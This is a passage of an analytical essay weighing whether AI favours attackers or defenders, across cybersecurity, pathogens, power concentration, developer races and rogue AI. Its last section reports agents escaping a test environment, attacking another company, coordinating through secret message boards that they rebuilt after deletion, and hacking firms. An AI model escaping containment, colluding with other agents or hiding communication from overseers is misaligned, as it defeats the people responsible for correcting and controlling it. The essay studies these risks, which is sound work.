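The first premise is easy to take for granted, because the companies that write about AI defence usually invest in it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) distinguishes these "leading-edge" organizations from those that lag behind. No matter how much the technology favours defenders, an attacker who invests a little has an advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

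Timing matters most when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose a new threat has a 1% chance each month of causing a permanent disaster, until defenders catch up and remove it. The chance of disaster is about 6% if they need six months and 21% if they need two years. If the harm were instead a $1 million theft that an insurer could repay, the two-year delay would cost $240,000 on average, and people could reasonably wait for defenders to catch up.

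Even a stable balance between attack and defence may be bad for both sides. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. The states do worst in between, where they need many weapons to deter each other and any war is large. A technology that gives defenders some help could therefore leave both states worse off if it moved them from a large attack advantage to the middle. The model assumes that each state can attack the other, so it fits rival armies better than a hospital defending itself against hackers.

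### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Much of the dispute is about the second premise, that both sides gain equally. Some people who study war argue that the relative ease of attacking and defending, which they call the offence–defence balance, rarely changes. The cost of computing has fallen roughly ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor security teams have won. Reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war has swung widely since 1400, with almost no long-term trend. One possible reason is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking or defending easier may not favour either side for long.

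This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of collapse. But deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense, because they also depend on how often states choose to fight and how many soldiers they send. The argument that attackers are also defenders is weaker for a lone attacker, who has little to protect. Weapons could leave the balance between states unchanged and still greatly increase the number of people one person can kill.

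Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. In Tullock's formula, doubling both efforts changes nothing. In their model of software flaws, it can help either side. Each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If a program has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number, the attacker ends up with the following:

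| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern when an army tries to break through a border, because a thin line of defenders leaves gaps and a dense one does not. They conclude that AI, by making searching easier, may favour attackers at first and defenders later.

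In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, defenders eventually gain if they can cover every point of attack and if full cover at a point stops the attack there, though they may gain in other cases too. Missile defence probably does not meet the first condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of missiles, partly because the missiles would interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect extra missiles on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. If each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and both sides fire the same number, then on average two get through when each side fires ten, and twenty get through when each side fires a hundred.

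*The Adversarial Discount* suggests the opposite for computer security, where a defender's early advantage can shrink as it invests more. In the earlier example with a moderate discount, the first unit of attack helps the attacker half as much as the first unit of defence helps the defender. Once the defender has invested a little under one unit, the next unit helps both sides equally. Even after losing its advantage on the next unit, the defender still ends up with fewer breaches than before AI.

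The two models differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender removes flaws for good, while the attacker in *The Adversarial Discount* uses AI to get around the defender's tools. Real defenders both repair code, which seems closer to the first model, and watch for intruders, which seems closer to the second, so spending on repair may hold its value better as attackers improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear, but most companies keep changing their software.

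Several researchers doubt that there is a single offence–defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence–defence balance, which depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the people involved. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They think attackers often have the easier job, as in software security. Lohn notes that people use the term for different things, such as the amount of damage or the difficulty of an attack. He thinks pushing the balance towards defence is more useful than working out which side it favours.

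Advocates of defensive acceleration want to develop technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, faster than those that help attackers. The best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Their case assumes that money and talent can make AI favour defenders, whether or not it does so by nature. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defence may also speed up the development of attacks, sometimes unpredictably. A defence can even encourage an attack, because a state that can vaccinate its own people has less to fear from releasing a pathogen.

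In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly for resilience, which means preparing society to limit both the chance and the severity of harm when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early-warning systems, technical expertise in government, whistleblower protections and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They oppose nonproliferation, which would limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that if everyone depends on a few models, a flaw in one exposes every service that uses it.

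They also argue that developers cannot build most of the protection into the models. A model cannot determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Mail filters, browsers and trained staff are better placed to stop the fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, over decades in many fields, which would give society time to adapt. But slow adoption helps only if attackers are slow too, and in software security the defenders usually have to wait. The public incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor propose address this problem, but a risk that needs such incentives does not correct itself.

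### Engineered pathogens

The hopeful argument fails for pathogens, partly because the two sides don't gain equally and mainly because of timing. Governments and drug companies can use AI to design treatments, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a reason to expect them to gain less than attackers. Even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

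The defenders' response also takes time. An outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every week reaches about 100,000 infections after ten weeks and about 100 million after twenty. Each week saved halves the number of infections by the time help arrives. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Americans outside its trials could not get the vaccine until December. Most of the delay came from testing, manufacturing and approval, which a better design tool does little to speed up.

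Zuckerberg disputes the size of the danger. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of bioweapons real but no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about them is already widely available online. The historical record suggests that few people have had both the skill and the wish to cause such harm. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI supplied the skill, because even a very small number of people with the wish could then cause it.

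Zuckerberg proposes to change strategy if harmful examples emerge. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Meta's competitor Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg's essay has no answer to a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for a harmful example is reasonable when the harm will be small. Nobody can guarantee that with a pathogen that spreads from person to person, and most of its victims would have no part in any contest.

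Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that defence could succeed by focusing on the suppliers of the necessary materials and equipment. Defending against every pathogen someone might make would require a countermeasure ready for each, which looks infeasible. There are far fewer suppliers, and checks could cover most of them. Zuckerberg wants governments to control physical production and distribution, and Narayanan and Kapoor want checks at procurement and screening. So even people who are comfortable with spreading AI rely here on rules that must be in place beforehand.

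### Concentration of power

Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. If one company or government has far better AI than everyone else, nobody can oppose it on equal terms, so the first premise fails. Spreading AI widely would create opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor share this concern, which is one of their main reasons for opposing nonproliferation.

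Even if everyone has access to AI, some people may be able to run more of it than others. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. An auction favours those with more money, so a company could use thousands of agents in a dispute with a customer who has one.

An AI that improves itself is a harder problem. Zuckerberg writes that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If everyone else's efficiency stayed the same, a developer using 1% of the world's computing power would then have slightly more effective capacity than all the others together. He suggests that several developers might reach this point at about the same time, and that they should commit most of their computing power to people's own goals. The first answer depends on the timing of discoveries and the second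 on the developers' restraint, so giving everyone an agent would not guarantee either.

Giving defenders a head start also conflicts with giving citizens equal access. Zuckerberg wants developers to share unfinished models with the government so that it can secure critical systems before the public release, and perhaps have an advantage for a while. This would help against hackers, but it would also give the government a lead over the citizens whom wide access is supposed to protect. He relies on privacy and limits on state power to prevent abuse.

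People can reverse a concentration of power while courts, elections and competition law still work. They may lose that ability if one lead helps its holder gain the next, as in lock-in, or if whoever holds the power controls those institutions. Rules can limit one person's power without a rival's AI. Zuckerberg, for example, acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled and is giving its independent board the power to approve safety criteria and check model releases against them.

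### A race between developers

When developers race, the rival's adoption causes the problem. Each company may cut safety work because the others might release first, and if they all cut it, none gains a lead. The fourth premise fails because the resulting balance is more dangerous, and the fifth fails because people outside the companies share the danger.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an AI race game for at least five rounds. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

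Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The best predictor was the other player's previous choice. In the fullest statistical models, which covered 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80–90% higher after the other player had done so.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both had just played Safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. These patterns all come from exploratory analyses that the researchers added after their planned tests found nothing. The game also left out harm to others, since each player risked only their own winnings.

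Zuckerberg describes the same pressure from inside the industry. He writes that even a two-month lead is very valuable and that the United States could lose its leadership if American releases were delayed by a month. Narayanan and Kapoor think the effect of racing depends on the industry. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They contrast this with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and companies had less reason to be careful. They also expect careless countries to suffer most of the harm from their own accidents, as with nuclear power, which would weaken the case for racing.

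Events in 2026 fit both views. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to stay inside a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so one developer's failure harmed another firm. But the developer was easy to identify, and Platformer reports that OpenAI then tightened security around its next model, Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet the new standards. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a statement asking the US government for a way to slow development.

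Rules could correct this risk if they covered all the main competitors. If every developer had to spend an extra month on safety tests, their order in the race would stay the same. A rule that bound only American companies would set them back a month against foreign ones, which is Zuckerberg's objection. An unsafe release might still cause harm that no later rule could undo.

### AI systems that escape human control

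The dispute about escaped AI concerns the first premise, and whether other AI systems count as a defending side. Zuckerberg thinks they do. He imagines many superintelligent agents with different owners and goals, competing with and checking one another. He adds that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so developers will have learned how to make AI do what its users want by the time billions of people use these agents.

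An agent's popularity is weak evidence that it serves its users well. In Anthropic's experimental market, people with the weaker agent got worse deals and thought them just as fair. Users can easily notice that an agent booked the wrong flight, but they would find it much harder to notice that an agent behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

Defending agents also need to be independent of the agents they oppose. If both run on the same model, they may have the same faults, as traders who use the same model make the same errors. They may even cooperate against people. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from the test environment, and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them. The case shows that a large number of agents won't necessarily check one another. But these agents came from one developer and were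 doing the same kind of task, so it doesn't show that agents from rival companies would cooperate too.

By August 2026, AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, asking what made Meta think anyone could control something far smarter than people. Zuckerberg draws a more hopeful lesson from Hugging Face, which used widely available open models to repair its vulnerabilities. The defender had AI and the damage was limited. But a technical company facing an agent that had escaped from a test is a much easier case than a system that has spread across the world and is trying to survive.

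Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, examined the harder case of a rogue AI spreading across the internet. Measures to stop the spread could severely disrupt essential services, and they would probably not work fully because the internet has so many alternative routes. A specialized AI that hunts the rogue one would be more precise, but nobody knows if it would work, and it might escape control too. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable.

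Defenders would also face delays and legal limits. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. A defending AI that obeys the law usually needs permission before it enters someone else's computer, while an escaped one enters without it. Defenders do have lawful access to money, staff and help from the authorities. These advantages matter more if the attack is slow enough for people to use them.

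Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect a system that misreads its instructions to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. They add that developers can inspect the internals of their own models, and that the defences society needs against criminals would also help against a rogue AI. The incidents of 2026 were discovered early and during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the tests caused harm outside the company, so testing is a safe way to discover such behaviour only if the developer can contain it.

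They acknowledge that one of their recommendations, the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise policymakers to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. How late policymakers could change course depends partly on where the AI runs. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down models that misbehave. A company can shut down a model running on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or that the model has made of itself elsewhere.
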